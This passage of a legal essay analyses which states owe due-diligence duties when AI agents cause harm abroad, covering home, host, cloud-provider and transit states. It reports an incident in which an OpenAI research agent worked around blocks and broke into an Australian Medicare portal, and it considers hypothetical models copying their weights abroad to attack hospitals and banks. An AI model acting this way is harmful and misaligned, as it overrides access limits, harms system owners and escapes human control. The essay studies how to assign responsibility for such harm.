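A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The ICJ applied this traditional rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), which concerned a company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom it said were Belgian. The court rejected the claim because the injury was to the company, and Canada was the state entitled to claim for it. It refused to base the right to claim on the owners' nationality. It also noted the company's real ties with Canada, where it had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers.

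The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection include an exception for companies registered in one state but run from another. The second state counts as the company's state of nationality if foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in that second state. Under this exception, a developer run from its home state could not change its nationality simply by registering a shell company elsewhere.

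These rules were written to decide which state may bring a claim on behalf of an injured company. They are still a sensible starting point for deciding which state must restrain a harmful one, because a state's power to regulate a company abroad normally rests on the same link between state and company. OpenAI is an American company with its main offices in San Francisco, so its home state is clearly the United States.

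Google DeepMind is a harder case because its headquarters are in London but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Suppose it trains a model in a data centre in a third country. Under *Barcelona Traction*, a British subsidiary remains a British company even if an American parent owns all its shares. Britain can regulate the subsidiary and the researchers who work in London. The United States can regulate the parent, which may make the final decision on whether to release the model. The third country has the chips on its territory, but it may know little about the training beyond how much electricity it uses.

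The United States could try to control the laboratory through its parent company, but governments have disputed such attempts. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments objected that the subsidiaries were European companies, a Dutch court refused to apply the ban, and the administration lifted it within months. The parent's home state therefore has a stronger case when it regulates the parent's own decisions, such as when to release a model and how much to spend on securing it.

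### May a home state regulate its companies abroad, or must it?

A state may regulate its companies' conduct abroad, but lawyers disagree about whether it ever has to. They have debated this mostly in the context of human rights. John Ruggie wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In his commentary, he said that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad, but does not generally forbid it either, provided they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. He saw strong policy reasons for home states to expect good conduct, but he did not call this a legal duty.

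In its 2017 General Comment 24, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that states must take reasonable steps to prevent companies under their control from infringing people's rights in other countries. A state can be responsible for reasonably foreseeable harm even if it did not foresee it, and even if other causes contributed. The treaty the Committee monitors, unlike many human rights treaties, has no clause limiting it to people within a state's territory or jurisdiction.

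Ruggie was describing the law as it stood in 2011, so the two texts do not strictly contradict each other. But the Committee was interpreting a single treaty, which the United States signed in 1977 but never ratified, and its general comments are authoritative but not binding. National laws do not settle the question either. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to look for and prevent serious abuses in their operations abroad, including those of their subsidiaries and suppliers. This shows that France thinks it may regulate such conduct, but not that it thinks it was obliged to.

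A 2018 text from another UN body, the Human Rights Committee, is harder for the United States to dismiss because the Committee monitors a treaty the country ratified in 1992, the covenant on civil and political rights. The Committee wrote that states must regulate activities taking place wholly or partly on their territory, expressly including those of companies, if the activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. However, this part of the text concerns only the right to life, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant does not apply outside American territory.

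Most of this debate is about mines or factories in another country, where both the company's conduct and the damage occur. When a developer runs an agent on its own servers at home, only the effects are abroad, so Ruggie's caution about foreign operations does not help the home state much. Under Corfu Channel, a state must already take care over what happens on its own territory. The debate matters far more when the developer rents machines abroad or a foreign customer runs the model. In those cases, the safer conclusion for now is that the home state may regulate but does not have to, unless it has accepted a treaty that requires more.

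### The Medicare portal breach

The 2026 intrusion into an Australian government portal was close to the simplest case for a home state's duty, because a single American company, OpenAI, had trained the model, was running it and could stop it. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, OpenAI's researchers were using the internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them.

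Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government later gave to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

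Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI found it on 11 August, in a review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counted 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the warning. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had used those 30 days because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. The warning went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

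Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 24 September, after telephoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Two days later, after reports that OpenAI's agents had also targeted American government websites, he said it was up to OpenAI to explain why this kept happening (The Queenslander, *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

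The government reviewed its own "arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", according to the title of the *Terms of Reference* published by the prime minister's department (PM&C). In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists among them that the government should consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and explore a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. That is close to the standard that due diligence sets for states, but Australia would apply it to the company. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

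As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Australia has made any legal claim against the United States. Albanese's office learned of the breach on the weekend of 19 September, and he had an opportunity to raise it on 23 September, Australian time, when he spoke briefly with President Trump at a dinner in New York. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes a warm conversation and a selfie, and does not mention the breach. Earlier that day, Trump had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Albanese did call for international standards, along with more than 20 other countries, but that was a proposal for new rules, not a complaint that Washington had broken an existing one.

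Officials may have complained privately. Australia also had good reasons not to make a claim even if it thought it had one, because the United States is its closest ally, the damage was small, and OpenAI was cooperating. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, observed that nobody had suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. That answers a claim that the intrusion was attributable to the United States, but a claim that the United States failed to take enough care would not require such an order. Australia has not lost the right to bring that claim. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, an injured state loses a claim only if it waives it or behaves as though it accepts that the claim has lapsed, and a few months' silence is not enough.

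Still, the affected government treated the breach as a matter between itself and a company. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall quotes Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a Georgetown University professor who thinks responsibility should rest solely on AI companies. If governments keep acting on that view, it will be harder to argue that states accept that the home state has a customary duty.

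### What the tests imply for the United States

If Australia did bring a claim, the Corfu Channel rule would be its best starting point. The agent probably ran on American servers, though this has not been publicly confirmed. If so, the intrusion into another government's system came from American territory, and Australia could argue that it violated Australia's sovereignty. States disagree, however, about how serious a remote intrusion must be to count as a violation.

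The argument is weakest on whether the United States knew of the breach. OpenAI did not discover it until August, and nothing public suggests that American officials knew of it in June. The intrusion was over by the time anyone knew, so Washington had no chance to stop it, whereas Albania had time to warn the British ships.

Australia could reply that American officials should have known that tests like this were dangerous. Some OpenAI employees apparently did. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company ignored them. But a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. The breach also happened a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, when officials had laboratory results such as Palisade's but the best-known intrusions into real systems had not yet happened.

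In 2017, Australia said that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it. That makes it harder for Australia to argue that the United States had a duty to act on something it should have known about but didn't, because Australia would be asking more of the United States than it has said states must do.

After a similar breach in 2027, the United States would find it difficult to plead ignorance if it had left this kind of testing unsupervised. American officials now know that agents in tests have entered other people's systems and that their own departments were among the targets. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get into the Department of Education's website. OpenAI says it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages,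 a precaution it could have taken earlier.

Australia has a weaker claim under the no-harm rule. The United States clearly had jurisdiction over OpenAI, but the 2001 articles require significant harm with a physical cause, and this breach exposed some unpublished statistics. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The breach took up officials' time, but nobody could tell Stone how much when he asked. The result might be different if an agent in a similar test had disabled hospital equipment.

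Human rights law adds little here. Under the Inter-American approach, the United States had the required control because it could order OpenAI to stop the agent, but no individual is known to have suffered harm. The genocide test does not apply to a break-in at a statistics portal, regardless of how much influence the United States has over OpenAI. Overall, the United States probably owed a duty of care over OpenAI's testing, and the public evidence does not show that it breached that duty.

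The delay after August is also relevant because the 2001 articles require a state of origin to notify, without delay, the states likely to be affected by an emergency. Even if that rule covered cyber incidents, American officials could have passed on a warning only if they had received one. A home state that does not require its developers to report such incidents may learn of them from the foreign victim. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

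### Does the duty end once copies have left?

The Medicare agent left nothing running in Australia, so OpenAI could end the activity by itself. If the agent had instead copied its weights to a foreign server and continued from there, the home state would have lost most of the control that justified placing the duty on it.

The argument for ending the duty is that the home state normally cannot enforce its rules on a foreign machine, whereas the state where the copy runs can. If the copy makes further copies, the home state may not know where they are. It would also be harsh to keep a state answerable for decades because one company once lost a model file, especially if others have since modified the model.

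But a home state can still help from its own territory. It can order the developer to close any accounts that the copies use and to hand over its records. It can also make the developer explain how to recognise the model's files, how the model tends to spread, and which weaknesses might help to stop it. It may also be able to give cloud companies orders about servers abroad.

The Australian case shows how valuable this knowledge is. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after its email. The case involved one brief intrusion into a system the government ran. A country looking for unauthorised copies on machines it does not run would presumably need more help, and Stone observes that companies such as OpenAI hold almost all the evidence.

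The 2001 articles on prevention support a continuing duty to share such knowledge. Article 12 requires the states concerned to exchange information relevant to preventing harm while an activity is under way, and to continue for as long as they consider it appropriate, even after the activity ends. The Commission evidently thought that a danger can remain after the original operation stops.

The *Alabama* arbitrators also treated Britain's duty as continuing after the ship left. Besides the failure to stop her from leaving, they found that Britain's later efforts to pursue and arrest her had been too feeble to achieve anything. They also criticised British colonies, where Britain again had power over the ship, for letting her into port several times instead of acting against her. A comparable failure today would be to let escaped copies keep using accounts or rented computers in the home state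 after someone had reported them.

Lawyers who favour a continuing duty may also cite Article 14(3) of the Commission's separate 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under it, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the duty. The Commission gave the example of Trail, where the breach lasted as long as the smelter kept sending fumes across the border. It added that a breach does not continue if the duty was only to stop something from happening in the first place.

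Whether the home state's breach continues after an AI system escapes depends on what counts as the event. If the event is the escape of the weights, the breach may be over within an hour, and whatever the copies do later is a consequence of it. If the event is the harm abroad, the breach continues for as long as the copies keep attacking. The no-harm rule fits the second view, because states must minimise the risk of harm, and that risk remains after the weights cross a border.

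However, Article 14(3) cannot create the continuing duty. A breach lasts only while the state still owes the duty, so citing the article to prove that the home state still owes one is circular. The duty has to come from another rule, and due diligence then limits it to what the home state can reasonably and lawfully do. A government can order a smelter to shut down at any time, but a developer's government may have no equivalent order to give once the copies run on their own.

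If the home state failed to supervise the developer and the weights escaped as a result, it must make reparation for the harm its failure caused, which can include harm done after the escape. The state could not easily excuse itself by arguing that it had lost control. Force majeure, the defence for states that events have made unable to comply with their obligations, is not available to a state whose own conduct caused the situation.

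A continuing duty matters most when the home state supervised the developer properly and the weights escaped anyway, without any breach by the state. If its duty ended with the escape, the state could lawfully withhold what it knows while copies of the system attacked its neighbours. That would be a strange result for a rule about preventing harm, and it is the best reason to think the duty survives in a reduced form, as a duty to warn, share knowledge and help.

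How much of the home state's duty remains should depend on what that state can still add. If anyone can download a model's weights, outside researchers may soon know nearly as much about it as the developer does, and the home state will then have little to add. But when a model is unreleased, like the one in the Medicare breach, the developer may be the only organisation that has studied it, and the home state may be the only one able to order the developer to share what it knows.

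## What do the states owe that host the servers or the cloud company?

When a system runs abroad, the state that hosts the servers has the most direct power over it. Its police can enter a data centre, and its courts can order the operator to close an account, without asking another government. An Australian law of December 2021 goes further and lets agencies take over the resources of critical infrastructure, including private cloud operators, to respond to a serious cyber attack (Sukumar 2022, *‘Responsibility to Detect?’*).

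A host state often doesn't know what the servers on its territory are being used for. A large data centre may serve thousands of customers at once. The company that owns the machines knows who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not what they compute, and the government knows even less. If someone rents a server in Finland and uses it to run an agent that attacks hospitals in Peru, the rental may look normal to the Finnish government. Under the Corfu Channel rule, Finland has to act only if it knew or should have known about the attack, so a dispute about a host state would mostly be about whether it met that test.

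### When does a host state know?

A host state clearly knows about an attack from its territory when another government tells it. Austria gave an example in its national position, which appears in *Due diligence*, an online guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Criminals in state A encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry. B traces the attack to A's territory and notifies A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, A has violated its duty, even though B cannot show that A was behind the attack. The result should be the same if the attacker is an AI agent on a rented server.

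The notice has to be specific enough to act on. Cloud companies move internet addresses from one customer to another, sometimes within minutes, so a useful notice gives the time of the attack as well as the address. The notice also has to reach the government, but victims often complain only to the cloud company.

A reporting law can narrow that gap. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, points to the European Union's NIS 2 directive, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents that substantially affect their services. But an agent may attack third parties abroad without affecting the data centre's own services, in which case the operator might have nothing to report.

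It is harder to say what a government should have known without being told. The server's location does not prove that the government knew, and Kreuzer also rejects a presumption of knowledge that the host state would have to disprove, though some scholars want one. Coco and de Souza Dias mention a narrower version, limited to non-commercial machines under the government's exclusive control. Under that version, a state would have to explain how an agent attacked foreigners from its national supercomputer, but not from one of many thousands of rented servers.

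Without a presumption, the affected state has to rely on warning signs that the host state ignored. Kreuzer lists several, including a jump in bandwidth, very large data transfers and a commonly known attack signature. These are more useful for an office network than for an AI data centre, where huge transfers are normal. Other signs on the list work better for AI because they concern the government's own actions, such as whether its investigators were already looking at the customer or whether its routine checks should have caught the attack.

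Governments disagree on whether such signs are enough. Kreuzer found that only New Zealand had explicitly rejected the "should have known" standard. Austria, the Czech Republic, Costa Rica and the African Union accept it, and Ireland accepts it where the facts can be established "to an appropriate level". Silence from other states should not count as agreement. Canada refers only to a state that "has knowledge", and adds that a state with limited technical means would probably not be expected to respond to something it had failed to detect. China's 2021 position uses the word "knowingly" without explaining it, and the United States does not accept a general duty. The clearest support for the standard therefore comes from states that host relatively little of the world's AI computing.

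### Must a host state watch its data centres?

Several governments that accept a binding duty, including Austria and the Czech Republic, agree with the UN experts that no state has to monitor everything on its networks. Kreuzer adds that a duty to monitor all digital activity would violate human rights law. In a data centre, such monitoring would mean looking through the medical records, private messages and trade secrets of people who aren't suspected of anything.

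This does not entitle a government to remain ignorant of harm. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that every state must set up the minimum laws and institutions, such as cybercrime laws, that it needs to learn of harm. They treat this as a duty to achieve a result, because a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by saying that it had done its best to build an agency and failed. The minimum still depends on the state's money and staff. Kreuzer reaches a similar conclusion but regards specific measures, such as mandatory incident reports, as good practice that the law does not yet require.

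The no-harm rule may require more. In its commentary to the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission expects governments to monitor hazardous activities on their territory. Most cloud computing is not hazardous in any ordinary sense, but a data centre where a developer tests unfinished agents with live internet access might be. A host state that knows of such tests has reason to ask how the developer contains the agents. The articles' requirement of physical harm remains an obstacle.

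Sukumar argues that automated threat detection will raise the standard for everyone. Older tools each watch one part of a network, such as a firewall or a cloud account. The newer systems he describes combine security records from every part, use machine-learning models to search them for unusual behaviour, and alert a person. A government could require operators to install such a system, or connect its own emergency response team to the systems companies already use.

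His legal argument starts from the Commission's view that due diligence includes keeping up with technology. If a tool can reveal an attack early, a state that could reasonably have used it should have known about the attack earlier. He also thinks actual knowledge often comes too late to be useful. Attackers take over machines well before they strike, and once an attack is under way, stopping it may disrupt the host's own services. Earlier alerts would let a state prevent harm as well as end it.

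The argument is strongest where a government already has monitoring tools. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that such a state must use them as far as possible within the limits of human rights law. If an automated alert had identified a server in March and nobody had opened the alert by June, the government could hardly plead ignorance. The argument is much weaker when used to require governments to buy the tools. Sukumar himself notes that poorer states may be unable to afford or import them, that attackers can corrupt the data the tools learn from, and that repressive governments could use due diligence as a pretext for surveillance.

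AI agents may also be hard to detect. Detectors flag unusual behaviour, but an agent with a paid account and a valid password may look like any other customer until it attacks. Even then, the alert would probably show the outgoing attack and not the model behind it. That is enough to justify closing the account, but the government still would not know whether copies exist elsewhere.

### What must the host state do once it knows?

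The *Tallinn Manual* gives the most detailed answer, in two rules. Rule 6 sets out a state's general duty of care over its territory. Under the commentary to that rule, the duty applies if the state knew of the harmful use or if a reasonable state would have known. Rule 7 requires a state to take all feasible measures to "put an end to" an operation that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for it. Patrick (2019) sets out and criticises both rules in *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle*.

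If an agent runs on a rented server, the government can simply order the cloud company to suspend the account, cut the machine's connection or hand over its disks. According to Patrick, a weak state may have to hire a private firm to do what its own staff cannot. A state may also let an operation continue for a while if the delay allows it to end the operation more completely, as when police watch a server to find the person behind it. That exception needs care with an agent that can copy itself, because at the speed of Palisade's copies, the agent could spread from one machine to several in an afternoon.

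The experts interpreted "prevent" here to mean "stop". A state must act once an attack has begun, or once it is reasonably sure that someone has taken material steps toward one. It does not have to make its networks safer in general or improve its ability to detect attacks. Patrick objects that this rewards governments for not monitoring their networks, because a government that avoids monitoring can truthfully say it didn't know about an attack, while one that monitors may find out and then have a duty to act.

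Coco and de Souza Dias also reject the reading. The experts justified it partly by the speed and number of online attacks, which make prevention difficult, but a duty of reasonable effort does not require the impossible. Governments also disagree. Canada limits the expectation to activity that is ongoing or about to happen, whereas Austria requires reasonable measures both to prevent a violation and to end it.

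For AI systems, Coco and de Souza Dias have the better argument. A duty that begins only with the attack makes some sense if switching off one machine stops it, but little if the system can set up its own replacement in another country before an official has read the complaint. Their argument supports precautions against a risk that the state has reason to know about, such as a customer whose agents have already broken into foreign systems, but it does not require the host state to treat every customer as a suspect.

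The *Manual* leaves another gap when a customer spreads an operation over many countries. Its experts refused to add up the harm, so if servers in twelve states each contribute a little to a serious attack, there may be no duty to act for any of them. Patrick considers this a serious flaw because attackers already spread their operations this way. Coco and de Souza Dias offer a way around it. The Corfu Channel rule covers acts contrary to another state's rights, and they think the *Manual* borrowed its threshold of serious harm from the separate no-harm rule.

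### Traffic that only passes through

An agent's commands may cross several countries before reaching a target. The *Manual* applies the same principle to these transit states, which must act if they know of a sufficiently serious operation and can do something effective about it. The African Union, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic also extend the duty to harmful activity that passes through a state's territory, and Australia's position refers to acts "routed through" it.

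In practice, a transit state will rarely have much to do. Routers choose paths automatically, the traffic is usually encrypted, and parts of one message may travel by different routes. If a state blocks one path, the traffic will normally take another. A transit state may help most by passing on a warning or preserving records that others can use to find the source.

Sukumar compares the Netherlands and Singapore, which both carry a lot of other people's traffic. The Netherlands accepts a binding duty of due diligence online, while Singapore has asked for more clarity about how much a state must know. He suggests Singapore's caution may reflect the insecurity of its region. He also expects automated detection to help states notice attacks in transit.

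Unlike a cable, a relay such as the one OpenAI's models used during the Hugging Face intrusion runs on a machine with an operator who can close the account. The country where the machine stands is therefore better understood as a host state for that part of the operation. It has a duty because the relay can be shut down there, but that duty is smaller than that of the state where the model runs, because closing the relay will not stop the agent.

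In *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Patro, a law student, worries that transit states escape responsibility too easily. Patro proposes dropping the knowledge requirement and asking each state to meet the highest cybersecurity standard it can afford. This would remove the incentive to remain ignorant. It would also make a state answerable for weak security even if it had no reason to suspect a particular attack. That goes far beyond the duty in Corfu Channel, and governments that dispute the present duty are unlikely to accept a stricter one.

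### Who owns the machines, and where do they stand?

Servers are often outside the home country of the company that runs them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the American share of the most advanced AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at under 5%. These figures count chips by who owns or controls them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that a company may build its data centres in other countries.

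Figures on where computing capacity is located are rougher than those on who owns it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. That estimate includes non-AI computing, so subtracting it from the ownership figures would not show how much American-owned AI computing is abroad. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region together host over 90% of the AI computing capacity projected for leading firms.

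Richardson and colleagues recorded who operated 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of those described as AI projects. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value. In 26 countries, every operator the study could link to an investment was American. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator, so the true shares could be quite different.

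The difference between hosting the servers and hosting the cloud company affects countries that built data centres at home to depend less on foreigners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run or have announced cloud regions in Indonesia, Singapore and India, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). If an AI agent on one of those servers attacks a hospital in another country, the country with the server is the host state, but the United States can give orders to the company. A rule that bound the states where cloud companies are based would therefore bind the United States far more often than any other country.

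### How far can the provider state reach?

The best-known example of this reach is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act. A cloud or communications company subject to American jurisdiction must now preserve or hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

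The officers serve the order on the company and never touch the foreign server themselves. An employee retrieves the data, and the company hands it over. American courts have differed on whether "control" requires a legal right to obtain the data or only the practical ability to do so. A company can ask a judge to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia.

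After an incident, investigators could use the Act to obtain valuable evidence, such as the customer's records, the agent's logs, and perhaps the weights stored in the account. But the Act deals with access to data and gives them no general power to make a company shut down a machine abroad. Sanctions come closer to such a power, because an American company must generally stop serving a customer the government has sanctioned, wherever the server is.

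What the company can do also depends on its business and on local arrangements. A cloud company that manages its own machines can suspend an account from thousands of kilometres away. A firm that only rents out space and electricity can cut the power but may be unable to log in. The Chinese company 21Vianet operates Microsoft's cloud service in China, so an order to Microsoft's headquarters may achieve much less there than in Ireland. Richardson and colleagues make the general point that a government's claim of jurisdiction over a data centre does not by itself give it control.

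Under the prevention rules, the provider state has jurisdiction over its company, including when the company rents out computing power abroad. It has a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over what the customer does with that computing power, especially if the customer is foreign. The 2001 articles also give priority to the territorial state.

The provider state does not have control as those rules use the term, because they refer to territory or to a government's own infrastructure. The CLOUD Act's test is only whether a company controls data. Denmark's position comes a little closer to covering the provider state because it mentions "other cyber infrastructure under its effective control", but a state that must act through a company, and perhaps a court, would have difficulty fitting that description.

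A few national positions would support a duty based on jurisdiction alone. The Czech Republic refers to activities in cyberspace "falling under their jurisdiction", although its more specific sentences refer to territory. Costa Rica goes further and recognises a general duty to prevent significant harm that originates from a state's "territory or jurisdiction", including non-physical harm caused through digital technology. If most states took Costa Rica's view, the provider state would clearly owe a duty over its companies' foreign servers.

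The state that hosts a cloud company may act through that company. There is a reasonable case that it breached a duty to prevent harm if it knew the company was running a dangerous AI system, could have stopped the service with a lawful order, and did nothing. The CLOUD Act does not create that duty, but it makes it harder for the United States to argue that servers abroad are beyond its reach.

### Using cloud companies to meet the duty

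Several researchers think states should regulate AI through the companies that supply the computing. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies check who their largest AI customers are, much as banks must check the identity of theirs. Heim and others developed the idea in 2024. As Richardson and colleagues summarise it, cloud companies could keep records, verify what AI developers say about their use of computing, and enforce the rules.

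*From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper by Luo, links the host state's obligations to due diligence. Where this duty applies, the state can meet it by requiring cloud companies to identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases. Luo does not claim that the companies owe a duty under international law. The demands on a company should grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm and with the company's influence over the customer.

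This would help both host states and provider states. It gives the government information without having officials read everyone's data, which answers part of the objection to monitoring. It works less well against small systems. Egan and Heim were concerned with the enormous computing power needed to train the most advanced models, whereas the model in Palisade's chain has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single well-equipped server. Identity checks on everyone renting such a server would cover many ordinary customers and would not stop an agent that used a stolen account.

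The United States came close to adopting such checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for cyber attacks. The department could have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners, or in particular countries, if those accounts were being used for such attacks.

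The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order behind the training reports but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks, and the rule was still not final by mid-2025. The proposal shows that an American government thought it could lawfully make its companies check, report and cut off customers on servers around the world. But both orders rested on American national security, so the proposal is not evidence that the United States felt legally obliged to do so.

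### Data embassies and the Saudi proposal

Some governments have separated the place where a server stands from the law that governs it. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that is under the legal authority of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Estonia keeps copies of important government records there so that the state could continue to function after an attack or invasion. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises as inviolable, so its officials generally need Estonia's permission to enter.

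The servers are still on Luxembourg's territory, just as a foreign embassy is on the territory of its host country. Suppose an AI system on Estonia's servers began attacking a third country. Estonia would have the stronger duty, because the machines serve its government and Rule 6 would cover them as infrastructure under governmental control. If Estonian officials were running the system, the attack might be Estonia's own act. The 2001 articles support this conclusion, since they shift the duty where a territorial state has to accept limits on its authority.

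Luxembourg would still have some duty to other states, because a treaty between two states cannot take away the rights of a third. It could not answer a complaint by saying that it had promised Estonia not to look. It could pass on the warning, press Estonia to act, and ask for consent to enter. Before the servers arrive, a careful host would settle how quickly the guest state must respond to such a request.

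Saudi Arabia has proposed similar arrangements on a much larger scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), and took comments until 14 May. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a "private" hub by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The "extended" and "virtual" hubs would involve companies, so commercial customers could also keep their data in Saudi Arabia under a foreign country's law.

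The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the law firm CMS, lists it as a draft not yet in force. The guide adds that, despite the proposal's name, it would deal with data hosting and would not regulate AI systems.

If Saudi Arabia adopted the law, the private hubs would raise much the same questions as Estonia's servers. The commercial hubs would be harder, because a private customer's agent could run in Riyadh under, say, French law. France would then have a stronger link to the agent than a company's home state usually has, because Saudi Arabia would have accepted French authority over what happens inside the hub. That would be a good reason to expect France to act first. But Saudi Arabia could not use its own statute as a defence against an affected state's claim, because a state may not rely on domestic law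 to justify breaking an international obligation. Only Saudi police could lawfully enter the building by force, unless Saudi Arabia had agreed otherwise.

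## What do the states owe where copies later run?

A host state can give orders to the customer who rented the server and the company that runs the building, and a court can reach both. When a system copies itself onto machines without permission, the state where those machines are located has no such customer. Nobody there built the model, bought access to it or agreed to run it, and the machines' owner may not know that anything is wrong.

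The state still has a duty to prevent harm. Under the Corfu Channel rule, a government that knows about unauthorised copies on its territory is in a similar position to Albania, which was held responsible for mines in its waters even though nobody had shown that it laid them.

The 2001 articles on prevention are a poorer fit. They cover only physical harm, and they expect a government to license risky activities in advance, but nobody applies for a licence to run an escaped copy.

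### A victim that is also a source

Suppose copies of the system take over 300 computers in a country's public hospitals and use them to break into banks abroad. The country is a victim, but the attacks on the banks also come from its territory. It may have a claim against the developer's home state if that state's carelessness let the system escape, but it still owes reasonable care to the states where the banks are. It cannot refuse to help those states in protest at the home state's conduct, because countermeasures may target only the state that broke the law.

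Being a victim does affect which steps are reasonable. Switching off 300 hospital computers at once could kill patients, and the 2021 report by United Nations experts calls for means that are "proportionate, appropriate and effective". The government could block the machines' connections to the banks first and replace the computers ward by ward. It would have a much weaker excuse for not warning the banks' governments, since a warning takes almost no effort.

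Copies that attack only foreigners may hardly trouble the owner of the machine they run on, so the owner may have little self-interest in removing them. In October 2016, malware called Mirai used hijacked cameras and video recorders to help knock major American websites offline, and many of the devices' owners noticed nothing. The duty of prevention matters most in cases like this, where the state has little reason of its own to act.

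### When does the duty begin, and what does it cover?

As with a host state, the duty to stop particular copies begins when the state knows or should know about them. Under norm 13(c), which is voluntary, the UN experts say a state that receives a warning should acknowledge it and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. They tried to make it easier for governments to respond by clarifying that acknowledging a warning does not mean agreeing with it, and that the warning does not by itself make the state responsible.

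A state also has to prepare before any copy arrives. The United Nations commentary to the 2001 articles describes a continuing obligation to identify risky activities. It also recalls the *Alabama* arbitration, in which Britain measured its duty by the care that governments ordinarily take at home. The tribunal objected that a neutral state must amend its laws if they are too weak. By analogy, a government could not excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power to disconnect an infected machine. It needs that power and an office that reads incoming warnings, but it does not have to search every home for copies.

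A state that discovers the copies late still has a duty to prevent harm from them. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ confirmed that states must prevent significant environmental harm even after some has occurred, if more is likely. The same reasoning fits copies that are still running.

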